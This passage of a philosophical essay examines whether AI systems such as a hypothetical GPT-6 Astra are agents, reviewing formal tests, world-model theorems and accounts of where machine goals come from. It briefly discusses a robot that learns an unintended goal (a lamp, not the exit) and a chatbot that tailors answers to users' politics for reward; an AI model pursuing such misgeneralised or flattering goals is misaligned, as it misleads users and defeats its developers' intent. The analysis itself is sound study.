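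The number of failures can mislead. If ten people drive into a closed road, they have made ten separate mistakes, and we may suspect that the signs were bad. Several Waymo cars may have made only one mistake between them, because they run the same software. Similarly, a thousand wins at the same game by copies of one model are not a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

The car that tried to get around the patrol cars is an awkward case because two explanations fit the same manoeuvre. It may have compared several paths and picked the fastest one to its passenger's destination, without recognising that the police were closing the road, which would be a bad decision by a minimal agent. Or it may have steered towards open road without comparing outcomes, because its training had linked that response to similar scenes.

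## What success in new situations implies about a system's inner workings

The driverless car's manoeuvre was either a chosen means to an end or something closer to a reflex, like a blink. According to step 4 of the generalisation argument, choice is the better explanation when a machine succeeds in enough new situations. Researchers have tried to make this claim precise, but their definitions sometimes classify the same machine differently.

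### A goal or a reflex

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the two kinds of explanation with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. A device, in their terms, is a system that we describe by a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is one that we describe by the goal its behaviour serves. If both descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

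P(behaviour if agent) / (P(behaviour if agent) + P(behaviour if device))

Suppose a car that compares paths would make the manoeuvre with probability 0.2, and a car that only reacts would make it with probability 0.01. The formula then gives a probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 95 per cent, that the car compares paths. But someone who initially gave that explanation only a 1 per cent chance should raise it to about 17 per cent on the same evidence.

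Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where they could move a triangle along any path. The reflex rules could use only the triangle's last move and whatever it was facing, which still allows 4^24 different rules. The goal-seeking explanation was that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favoured goal-seeking by more than 900 to 1. It strongly favoured the reflex explanation when the triangle ran in circles. It also favoured the reflex explanation when the triangle turned at each wall, even though that behaviour could be described as wanting to avoid walls.

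On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the goal-seeking explanations allowed only a single goal, the reflex explanation came out as far more probable. Goal-seeking became far more probable once its explanations also allowed the goal to change, although the path was the same. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective in that it depends on which explanations are included.

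The method explains why success across many situations counts for more than success in one. A list of reflexes usually has to grow with each new kind of situation, while a description of a goal can stay short. Orseau and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well by reacting to the position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win" takes four words. They think it is very natural to describe the network the second way, even though it is entirely reactive. But a short description of a system's behaviour may leave out how the system produces it, and minimal agency depends on whether anything selects the behaviour for its effects.

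### Changing what an action does

According to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), watching a system cannot show whether its behaviour suits its situation only by luck. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything that was trying to, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The test of swapping the keys in a maze game works on the same principle.

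Their own example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only three times in four and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that is after the cheese will switch after learning of the change through repeated trials. A clockwork mouse that always chooses right does equally well before the change, but gets the cheese only 30 per cent of the time after it.

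The same kind of experiment can separate ends from means. If the experimenters break the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, changes to the ice no longer affect the mouse's choice, so reaching a particular square was only a means. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, identifies a system's goal by which changes the system adapts to. A chatbot that adjusts its answers to each user's politics might have the goal of pleasing the user or of getting more reward. Finding out which would require a further experiment in which pleasing the user no longer brings more reward.

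Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat is an agent, because it does not adapt when somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. Its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. The same goes for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced different behaviour, so the training process is an agent, but the finished network generally is not, because its behaviour no longer adapts.

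A system can adapt without changing its weights if it carries what it learns from one move to the next, so GPT-6 Astra could still be an agent even if its weights stayed fixed while it played. Astra had the same few controls in games with different rules, and it won nearly all of them, which it could hardly have done without finding out what the controls did in each. This is close to the experiment Kenton and colleagues have in mind, but the games also look different, and training might have tied certain moves to certain kinds of screen. A cleaner version would keep the screen the same and change only the effects of the controls.

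A similar experiment could help show how the driverless car chooses its route. In a simulator, engineers could present the same patrol cars and gap but put the passenger's destination behind the car. A car that compares paths should no longer take the gap, while one that steers towards open road should still take it.

AlphaGo's policy network is a harder case, and the two definitions classify it differently. If the rules changed so that its winning moves now lost, the frozen network would keep playing them until it was retrained. A human player unaware of the change would also keep playing them, but would only need to be told about it to adapt. Kenton and colleagues would therefore deny that the network is an agent, while Orseau and colleagues' method favours describing it by its goal. Each view is partly right, because the network makes its moves because similar moves led to wins during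 training, but nothing in it checks whether they still do.

### What broad competence requires

Adapting to new consequences seems to require some grasp of what actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. The proof concerns a system that receives a goal, observes its environment and picks an action. The environment has a finite number of states, any state can be reached from any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The system can see everything relevant and always responds the same way to the same history and goal.

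A goal can consist of several steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also allow alternatives, such as cleaning the two rooms in either order. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. For every goal up to that depth, the system's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the system's maximum failure rate.

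A world model, in this theorem, is a set of estimates of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues prove that for any n above 1, one can work out such estimates from the system's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an event has a probability of 0.5, a system with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals 101 steps deep must estimate that probability to within about 0.07. If the goals are 10,001 steps deep, its estimate must be within about 0.007. At that depth, even a system that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must estimate the probability to within about 0.02.

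The proof works by offering the system something like a series of bets. Imagine a worn key that opens a gate with probability 0.7. The researcher gives the system ten tries with the key and an either-or goal, which it meets if the gate opens at most r times or if it opens more than r times. The system's actions reveal which alternative it is pursuing. If r is 6, a perfect system pursues "more than 6", which has a probability of about 0.65. If r is 7, it pursues "at most 7", which has a probability of about 0.62. The researcher can infer from this switch alone, without looking inside the system, that the key works with a probability of roughly 0.65 to 0.74. Setting goals with more tries narrows the range.

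Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on systems that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. They trained the systems on random moves in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every system failed completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the systems learned to handle deeper goals.

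The result does not extend to systems that need only get the next step right. Such a system can know which of two keys is more likely to open the gate without knowing how likely either is, and Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from its choices. So the theorem does not apply to the network that adds numbers on a clock, because that network answers one question at a time.

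It also guarantees little about rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001, a system with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals 101 steps deep could be wrong about that probability by nearly five times its value. This is a problem for the generalisation argument, since situations that no designer foresaw are often rare. The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same, though the goals may be new to the system.

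An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), deals with changed environments. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. Knowing which diseases and symptoms usually occur together is not enough, because the treatment may have changed those patterns.

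Richens and Everitt prove that if a system makes the best decision under every change in a very large set, then in almost all environments one can use its decisions to reconstruct the causes and probabilities that matter to its success. They assume that the system knows what has changed and that the best decision depends on the environment. Their proof works by mixing different changes in varying proportions and finding the point at which the best decision switches. If the system's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstruction is slightly less accurate and may miss weak causes.

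Their theorem also assumes that the system's decision does not affect the part of the world that determines how good the decision was. This is true of classifying pictures but not of playing a game. An image classifier that coped with every such change would therefore need a causal model. Yet on Butlin's account, it would have that model without being even a minimal agent, because its labels are not a means to anything.

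### A model without a purpose

The 2025 theorem does concern systems that affect their environment, but it doesn't show that they have a purpose either. Richens and colleagues relate their result to two older problems. Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a model. Their procedure derives the model from behaviour and a goal. Because the researcher has to supply that goal at the start, the procedure cannot show that the system wants anything.

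They also warn that they have proved only that the system's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the system uses one to plan. Suppose someone with unlimited time and storage wrote down the best action for every goal and situation. A system that followed this table would meet the theorem's conditions, and one could recover the environment's probabilities from the table, even though the system would only look up its answers, like Block's machine. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly observes that even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

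The theorems therefore support half of step 4. They show that a system that succeeds broadly enough must contain information about what actions lead to, but they don't establish whether it uses that information to choose its actions. Neither theorem strictly applies to ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover both the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the assumption that the system sees everything, but it doesn't cover cases where the system must discover the rules and the goal.

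There is more direct evidence that GPT-6 Astra used a world model. In the maze with guards, it wrote and used a program to predict the patrols, and that program is an explicit world model.

### Real goals and useful descriptions

If a machine passes all these tests, we can still ask whether it really has a goal or whether we just find it useful to say so. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks these two things are much closer than they sound. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, describes Dennett's three stances. From the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from the laws of physics. From the design stance, we predict it from the system's function, as most of us do with alarm clocks. From the intentional stance, we ascribe beliefs and desires to the system and expect it to act on them. Anyone who sees a mouse run from a cat and says it is afraid is taking the intentional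 stance, and needs no knowledge of the mouse's nervous system. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if we need this stance to make sense of its behaviour.

Dennett still thinks that beliefs and desires are real patterns. He imagines a Martian scientist who can calculate everything from physics. The Martian could predict each movement of a frightened mouse but would miss the pattern it shares with other frightened mice, whose particles move quite differently.

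In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any verdict about agency depends on prior choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. Examining a system is not enough to settle whether it meets each of these conditions. We also have to decide, for example, whether a stick is part of the man feeling his way with it, and whether a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. A fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs counts as adaptive if any change in its output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

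Similarly, Kenton and colleagues found that the goal their method identifies depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the researcher leaves the cheese out of the mouse example, the mouse's position will look like its goal.

Abel and colleagues admit that they have no formal proof, and they go too far in calling the choices arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose to measure a train's speed from the platform, the result is not up to us. Some frames are also much better than others. Abel and colleagues joke that a rock might have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock, but assuming this goal predicts nothing about the rock that we didn't already know. They themselves suggest that we might choose between frames by how well they predict or explain.

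The choice of boundary matters for GPT-6 Astra. The model's weights alone keep no record from one move to the next, but the weights and the harness's memory together form a system that learns during a game what each key does. Someone who says that Astra adapts and someone who says that it is a fixed function may therefore be talking about different systems. Richens worked on both the frame-dependence paper and the two theorems. They are consistent because the theorems take the boundary, the actions and the goals as given.

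Timaite and Castelle (2025) take a more radical view in *Agents without Agency*. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not something in the system, and that the attribution varies with the observer and the setting. They think it makes no sense to call AI models increasingly agentic, and they suspect that such talk helps companies avoid blame. They are right that people disagree about which chatbots are agents, and their suspicion may well be justified. But what people attribute to a machine does not affect whether it presses a different key after the keys have been swapped.

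At the opposite extreme, Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, holds that the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions. Such a model includes actions the system never takes and what would happen if it took them. Both machines and animals can be agents on this definition. For Davoody Beni, agency is a genuine kind, and the ability to make such models explains the other properties agents share.

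Under the definition, it matters whether a system makes its model or merely contains one. The table of best actions contains enough information to compute the results of other actions, but it never computes them. If containing the information were enough, the table would be an agent. Astra's program for predicting the patrols fits the definition much better, because Astra made it during the game.

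### What behaviour alone can settle

Behaviour alone never proves that a system has a goal. Abel and colleagues recall an old result that any behaviour is consistent with valuing nothing. If every outcome is worth zero to a system, whatever it does is as good as any alternative. To infer a goal, we have to prefer some explanations to others, for instance because they are simpler. We usually judge other people this way too.

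Wong divides research on agency into two approaches. In the behavioural approach, researchers examine whether a system acts like an agent. Its weakness is that people attribute agency too readily, and in a 1944 experiment they even attributed it to moving geometric shapes. In the architectural approach, researchers start with clear cases of agents, usually humans or other animals, and study what inside them makes them agents. Its weakness is that it favours systems with insides like ours, although a nervous system may not be the only way to choose behaviour for its effects.

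Wong concludes that we need both behavioural tests and evidence about a machine's inner workings. If we found that nothing inside a machine could plausibly support agency, as with Block's lookup machine, we would stop calling it an agent, however strict the behavioural tests it had passed. Wong's paper also gives three reasons why researchers doubted that ChatGPT was an agent. One was its poor performance on tests such as Chollet's grid puzzles, which recent models solve almost perfectly. Another was that nobody understood how its architecture produced its abilities, which is still largely true of today's models.

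Behaviour tells us more about the inner workings of actual machines than of imaginary ones. A big enough lookup table could pass any test, including the one with swapped keys, if its makers had filled in the right response to every possible result. Shieber's calculation suggests that nobody could build such a table for long conversations. So when a real machine keeps adapting, in many different games, to changes its makers did not choose, we can reasonably conclude that something in it works out what to do. On present evidence, that is true of GPT-6 Astra with its harness, which is a good reason to call the combination a minimal agent.

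Behaviour is much less informative about how the machine works out what to do. To learn that, researchers have to examine its internals. In work described by Richens and Everitt, Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. When they altered that representation directly, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when the new position was unlike anything in its training. This showed that the model used the representation to make its predictions. But it had learned only which moves were legal, and its training gave it no reason to prefer a winning move to a losing one.

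## Where a machine's goals come from

If the developers of the Othello model had rewarded it for winning, it might well have learned to prefer good moves. Training can therefore supply a goal as well as a method. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of training supply goals, and about whether the resulting goal belongs to the machine or to the people who trained it.

### Dretske's account of action

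The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that behaviour is action when thought controls it, and that thought gets this control through learning. As Butlin sets out the theory, an output of a system is an action if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has an internal state that tends to occur when some feature of the environment is present.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
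3. It learns this partly because the state tends to occur with that feature.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks at one while exploring, the pellet tastes good, and a connection forms between the state and the pecking. The third condition matters most. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would seldom have got the bird a pellet, and the connection would not have formed. The bird now uses the state as a sign of red pellets. For Dretske, being in that state amounts to believing that there are red pellets ahead, and what the bird believes helps to explain why it pecks.

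Dretske distinguished the event that triggers a behaviour from whatever caused that event to have that effect. His example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its "structuring causes". Similarly, the sight of a pellet triggers a bird's peck, but learning explains why the sight leads to pecking rather than singing.

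In 1991 Daniel Dennett objected that it was unclear why learning had to make the connection, since evolution or a designer could make it too. One answer is that far too many things would then be agents. A thermostat has an internal state that goes with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so something in it must keep track of the season. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying, and it amounts to little more than the observation that the learning requirement gives the verdicts we wanted. He suggests adding that agents need some independence from what their designers knew.

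The idea of a structuring cause suggests a fuller answer. An engineer connected the thermostat's sensor to the heating because the engineer knew what the sensor detects. The bird's visual state became connected to its pecking because that state goes with red pellets, a fact that affected the bird directly, without anyone having to know it. But this difference doesn't help much with the plant, since no engineer was involved there either.

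A trained network seems to be on the bird's side of this line. Yet Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because genuine intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. This surprises Butlin, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial networks five years earlier. It is hard to see why being artificial would rule out learning, since people build a network and it then learns.

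*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply published in the same year, questions even the assumption that a system must acquire its states by learning. A system can acquire a new state that represents something, or a state it already has can begin to do so. Engineers could therefore build a machine with states "destined" to become representations. For example, a robot might leave the factory with a detector already wired to its gripper, and the detector might come to represent red pellets only after the robot had dealt with some.

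### What reward adds

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier, develops a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas. Because of that correlation, it learns to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs. It therefore meets all three conditions, yet it isn't pursuing anything.

His amendment requires the learning to be sensitive to what outputs lead to. The system must pick up information about which situation each output leads to, given the current one, and use it to get more reward over a whole episode, such as a complete game. Reinforcement learning does this, and one step of the arithmetic shows how.

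Suppose that a character in a game is standing next to a key. Picking up the key scores nothing, but it opens a door to a room full of treasure. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones. Suppose picking up the key earns no reward, the system's estimate for picking it up is 4, its estimate for then opening the door is 10, and γ is 0.9. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The learning rate is the fraction of the error that the system adds to its old estimate. If it is 0.1, the estimate for picking up the key rises from 4 to 4.5.

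The system's estimate for the key has risen even though the key has never earned it a point. If there is also a coin worth 6 points that leads to a dead end, the system will at first prefer the coin. As long as it sometimes tries the key and its estimate for the door stays at 10, its estimate for the key will pass 6 at the fifth update and keep rising towards 9. From then on, it takes the key because the key leads to the door. Credit also passes further back, so the estimate for a step that leads to the key will eventually reach about 8.1.

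AlexNet's training could never produce this result, because it takes no account of what comes next.

Butlin argues that rewarding a system gives it a goal, although reward could in principle produce only a set of habits. He starts from a common theory of biological function, according to which the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts persisted through natural selection by pumping blood. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. If a gas hose leaks and the fumes overcome everybody who comes to repair it, the leak will last because of its effects, but stopping repairs is not its function. Butlin follows other philosophers in holding that learning from feedback, like natural selection, does create functions. Although a function can belong to a part, like the heart, a goal belongs to a whole system, because only the whole system goes through a sequence of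 situations and produces a sequence of outputs, some of which we can explain by the reward they tend to bring.

### A history or a present ability

On this account, whether something is an agent depends partly on its past. A system that learned to play Atari games is still an agent after its developers fix its weights, because its behavior still results from a process that was sensitive to the effects of its moves. The same reasoning applies to AlphaGo's policy network, which reacts to a position without searching ahead.

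Butlin also considers a copy. Developers could record what the Atari system does in each situation and train a second network to do the same, by giving it the right move every time. The two would play alike, but Butlin says that the copy is not an agent, because its own learning never took account of where the moves led. His amended account and Dretske's original conditions therefore give different verdicts on several systems:

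| System | Does it meet Dretske's three conditions? | Did its learning depend on what its outputs led to? | Is it an agent for Butlin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | It did not learn | No |
| AlexNet | Yes | No | No |
| Robot programmed to get through one particular maze | No | It did not learn | No |
| Atari system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network trained to copy the Atari system | Yes | No | No |

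It is awkward that two machines with the same behaviour should differ in this way. Butlin accepts something even stranger: a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. In practice, the machines' histories would probably leave different traces inside them. The Atari system contains an estimate of the reward each possible move will bring, including the moves it rejects. The copy does not need such estimates, since it only had to reproduce the chosen move. Researchers who looked inside could then tell which machine selects its moves for their effects without relying on its history.

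The maze robot is a more serious problem for Butlin. He accepts that its outputs are instrumental but denies that it is an agent, because it did not learn. For the same reason, he denies agency to programs that plan with a model their programmer supplied. This learning requirement would exclude the robot taxi, and Samuel's draughts program with the learning switched off, although both choose behaviour for its effects. The requirement is better suited to the question of how much a machine owes to its designers.

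### Language models after two kinds of training

Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models trained only to predict text are not agents. During this training, a model guesses the next word, compares its guess with the actual word and adjusts its weights. The guess has no effect on the text that comes next, so the model cannot learn to exploit such effects. When people use the model, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Choosing words for what they make possible later would then be useful, but the training has not taught the model to do this.

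Looking ahead is not enough to make a machine an agent either. Some translation systems compare several complete sentences before outputting one, to find the most likely sentence. Their choice does not depend on what input they will receive next.

Developers now usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. OpenAI made an early example, InstructGPT, by refining GPT-3 with rewards based on people's judgements of its replies. Whether such a model meets Butlin's condition depends on what we count as one output. If a whole reply is one output and ends the episode, the model's task is like choosing between fruit machines with different payouts. Butlin says that systems which solve such problems are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. But if each word is an output, an early word changes what the model has to continue from, and the reward can make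 the model more likely to repeat an opening because it led to a good ending.

Longer tasks remove this ambiguity. Suppose developers reward a model for repairing a faulty program, and the model can run the program any number of times. Running the program doesn't repair it, just as picking up the key doesn't score points, but the result helps the model find the fault. If the model learns from its rewards to run the program first, it has learned instrumental behaviour.

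A model can also behave instrumentally by predicting what its actions will lead to, without having been rewarded for that particular task. Butlin imagines a chatbot that can predict how a user would respond to each possible reply. It would be an agent if it could also evaluate the resulting conversations and choose its reply accordingly, but not if it could only predict them. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in the maze with guards when it predicted the patrols and used code to search for a way through. However OpenAI trained it, Astra with its harness was choosing moves based on where they would lead.

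### Goals that nobody chose

Developers choose the reward for a system trained by reinforcement learning, but *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that the system may not adopt the reward function as its goal. Suppose a robot is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and every training maze happens to have a green lamp beside the exit. Heading for the lamp works as well as heading for the exit. When somebody moves the lamp to a far corner, the robot goes to the corner instead of the exit.

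On Butlin's account, the robot's history of rewards suggests that its goal is to get reward, which only the exit brings, so in the corner it is failing by its own standard. But if we move the lamp around and the robot always follows, the experiments of Kenton and colleagues will identify the lamp as its goal. Butlin says that his account is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so the two approaches need not contradict each other. His account identifies the standard that training created, while the experiments identify what now guides the robot's behaviour.

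A robot that follows the lamp has a goal that no designer chose or wanted, so one might naturally conclude that this goal, at least, is the robot's own.

A machine can also have several conflicting goals. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that an agent needs some way to keep its goals from undermining one another. His example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat but also to keep the respect of friends. People balance such goals by giving each a fairly stable weight.

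A delivery robot without stable weights on its goals could make choices that together leave it worse off on all of them. It might take a steep short cut that saves two minutes but uses an extra 5 per cent of its battery, then a gentle detour that saves 4 per cent of the battery but adds three minutes. Each choice serves one goal, but the robot ends up a minute later and with 1 per cent less charge than if it had taken neither route.

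Shea thinks researchers have overlooked this coherence requirement because of how they define agency. If having goals just means behaving in a pattern that goals explain, as in Dennett's intentional stance, then a system with goals is somewhat coherent by definition. But if it means having certain internal representations, a system could have any number of them and still act in ways that undermine each other, so coherence has to be an extra condition. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent too. He adds that the risk of incoherence grows as a system gets better at pursuing goals, because it then has more ways to undo its own work.

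But coherence doesn't make the goals the system's own. The company that runs the delivery robot could set how much battery charge a minute is worth. The robot's goals would then be coherent, even though they all came from the company.

### Shea on purposes of one's own

In a later article in *Mind & Language*, *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) grants that AI systems have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which are just links in chains of causes. But Shea holds that there are two fundamentally different kinds of purpose, and that present AI agents act for purposes others have imposed on them, while living things have purposes of their own.

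According to Shea, purposes in nature arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", and nothing like this happens in current AI systems, even those that start to pursue goals their developers did not want.

That last point answers the suggestion about the green lamp. A goal can differ from what the developers wanted and still not originate in the machine. The robot heads for the lamp only because doing so used to bring the reward that people had chosen. Its goal is a by-product of their purpose, just as a badly cut key is a by-product of a locksmith's attempt to make a good one. Nobody wanted a key of that shape, but that doesn't mean the key has a purpose of its own.

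Shea thinks that AI systems could also come to have such purposes. He knows that appeals to biology can look like prejudice in favour of our own kind, and he says that the source he has identified is not restricted to organisms. He already sees "tiny hints" of AI systems developing in this way. He thinks it important that they can also develop in other ways, because people can then choose to build ever more powerful tools and leave such purposes to living things.

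Shea accepts that AI agents act for purposes and denies only that the purposes are their own, so his conclusion is compatible with calling GPT-6 Astra a minimal agent. It is also compatible with the defence of machine agency in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), which replies to critics who say that we merely find it useful to talk as if AI systems were agents. The paper argues that if we need to ascribe beliefs and goals to a system to explain what it does, this is good evidence that the system really is an intentional agent. That may be right, but it is evidence that the goals are in the system, and somebody could have put them there.

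### Cochrane on sub-goals

The philosopher Tom Cochrane objects to calling these systems agents at all. In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), he defines agency as the capacity to act towards one's own goals, and says that a system has it only if those goals do not depend on a human. A thermostat regulates the temperature without having the goal of doing so, just as a book refers to things without having the goal of referring to them.

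Cochrane acknowledges that AI agents do more than carry out a list of steps. In recent incidents, they have developed complex sub-goals that the people who set their tasks did not expect. But he argues that a sub-goal is "literally meaningless" apart from the aim it serves. A footballer's sub-goal of running past a defender makes sense only because the footballer is trying to score, and scoring is just making a ball cross a line unless somebody is playing football. Similarly, he says, whatever an AI agent sets out to do while completing a task gets its meaning from the people who set the task.

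Cochrane is right that sub-goals depend on larger goals, but this doesn't show that the agent must be someone else. A plumber who turns off the water before mending a customer's tap has a sub-goal that depends on the customer's wish for a working tap. The plumber still chooses to turn off the water, and does so for its effects.

He could reply that the plumber also has a reason for taking the job, such as earning money to feed a family. If we keep asking why the plumber is doing something, we eventually reach something the plumber cares about, whereas with an AI agent we reach what its user or developer wanted. This difference explains why unexpected sub-goals are poor evidence that a machine has a purpose of its own. It doesn't affect whether the machine has minimal agency, which doesn't depend on where the goal came from.

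Cochrane argues that caring depends on being alive. On this view, living things can generate their own goals because their mental activity develops out of the processes that constantly rebuild their bodies and keep them alive.

### Staying alive as a goal

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023) explains in more detail how life could be a source of goals. He starts from autopoiesis, which means that a living thing manufactures itself. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, among other things. The proteins fold into their working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings, which the cell maintains by controlling what passes through its membrane. The cell makes the membrane out of its own products. Each process therefore depends on others that it helps to keep going. A candle flame also lasts only as long as it uses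 up energy, but it doesn't build the parts that keep it burning.

Jaeger holds that the first goal of any organism is to go on existing, and that nobody gave it this goal. To stay alive, the organism must act in ways that suit its surroundings. A bacterium can tell nutrients from toxins and swims towards the nutrients without needing to think. An algorithm, by contrast, always works on behalf of a person or organisation that provides its instructions, objectives and data. Jaeger accepts that this is easy to overlook in machine learning, because developers supply the objective so indirectly.

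Jaeger says that people have long known how to simulate self-producing systems on a computer, although no current AI system is built on these principles. He doubts that even a very good simulation would be alive, because engineers keep software as separate as possible from hardware. In a cell, by contrast, the molecules that read the genes are themselves made by reading the genes. A program that maintained itself in a computer's memory would not maintain the computer, and Jaeger thinks that putting the program in a robot would not remove the separation.

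Some of Jaeger's claims about what algorithms can do already look dated. He wrote that they cannot create new representations of what they know, but GPT-6 Astra invented a notation for its notes and wrote a program to represent the patrols. His argument about goals does not depend on those claims. Its strongest point is that success and failure make a difference to an organism itself. A bacterium dies if it fails to find food, while AlphaZero is no worse off after losing a game of chess.

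He is less convincing when he concludes that an algorithm either acts on behalf of an agent or does not act at all. A solicitor acts on behalf of a client and still decides which witness to call. Algorithms serve other people's goals, which shows that they lack purposes of their own, but he needs a further argument to show that they do not act.

It is also unclear how much the need to stay alive can explain about an organism's goals. Jaeger says in a footnote that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves, usually to the benefit of their relatives, and that human suicide is a harder exception. Someone who spends forty years collecting stamps also has a purpose of their own, though the stamps do nothing to keep them alive. Self-maintenance may explain how creatures with purposes came to exist without explaining each purpose they have.

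### A definition that leaves room for machines

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) use similar ideas but draw a less restrictive conclusion. They give three conditions for agency: a system must make itself a distinct individual, be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings, and regulate those interactions according to norms. They find that even very simple precursors of cells can meet all three. They then leave out the biological details and define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adjusts its interactions with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so.

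The Stanford Encyclopedia's summary presents this as a requirement of metabolism, but the definition is more general. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the necessary organisation is not restricted to living organisms. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk also notes that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and uses them to argue that systems of people and machines can be autonomous agents.

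GPT-6 Astra has difficulty meeting each condition. People set the system's boundaries by deciding which harness to attach to the model. Astra actively produces moves during a game, but somebody else starts the game. The norm it follows is to win, and winning does not help Astra maintain itself.

Winning can help Astra survive, since companies keep successful models in service and retire the others, but there is no sign that Astra chose its moves in the games in order to stay in service. A popular kettle also stays in production because it works well, yet nothing in it adjusts how it boils water for that purpose. A machine that did regulate its behaviour to keep itself running would be much closer to meeting the definition. If it also obtained its own power and replaced its own worn parts, the fact that it was not alive would not be enough reason to deny that it had any purpose of its own.

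### Systems that revise their own goals

Some researchers think that AI systems have already moved beyond goals that others impose. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) proposes the idea of "synthetic teleology", an engineered capacity to generate goals and regulate them through self-evaluation. It describes the process with an equation:

Gₜ₊₁ = f(Gₜ, Sₜ, Δ, Eₜ)

Here Gₜ is the system's current goal and Sₜ is what it has learned about its situation. Δ is the gap between the outcome it intended and the one it got, and Eₜ is the set of constraints, such as budgets and safety rules. The function f combines these to produce the next goal, Gₜ₊₁.

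The paper's example is an AI agent that sets out to write a survey of agentic AI in finance. It searches the databases and finds much less evidence than the survey would need. Given its time limit and the need to stay relevant, it adopts a new goal of surveying agentic AI in general, with a section on finance. The paper concludes that the system has revised its own objective, not merely chosen better actions.

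This ability is useful, and AlphaZero lacks it, since it never reconsiders whether to win. But the example shows less than the paper claims. Whoever asked for the survey presumably wanted something informative about AI and finance, and the new plan serves that wish better than the old one. A man sent to buy raspberries who brings back strawberries because the shop had no raspberries has revised his objective in the same sense, but he is still shopping for the person who sent him.

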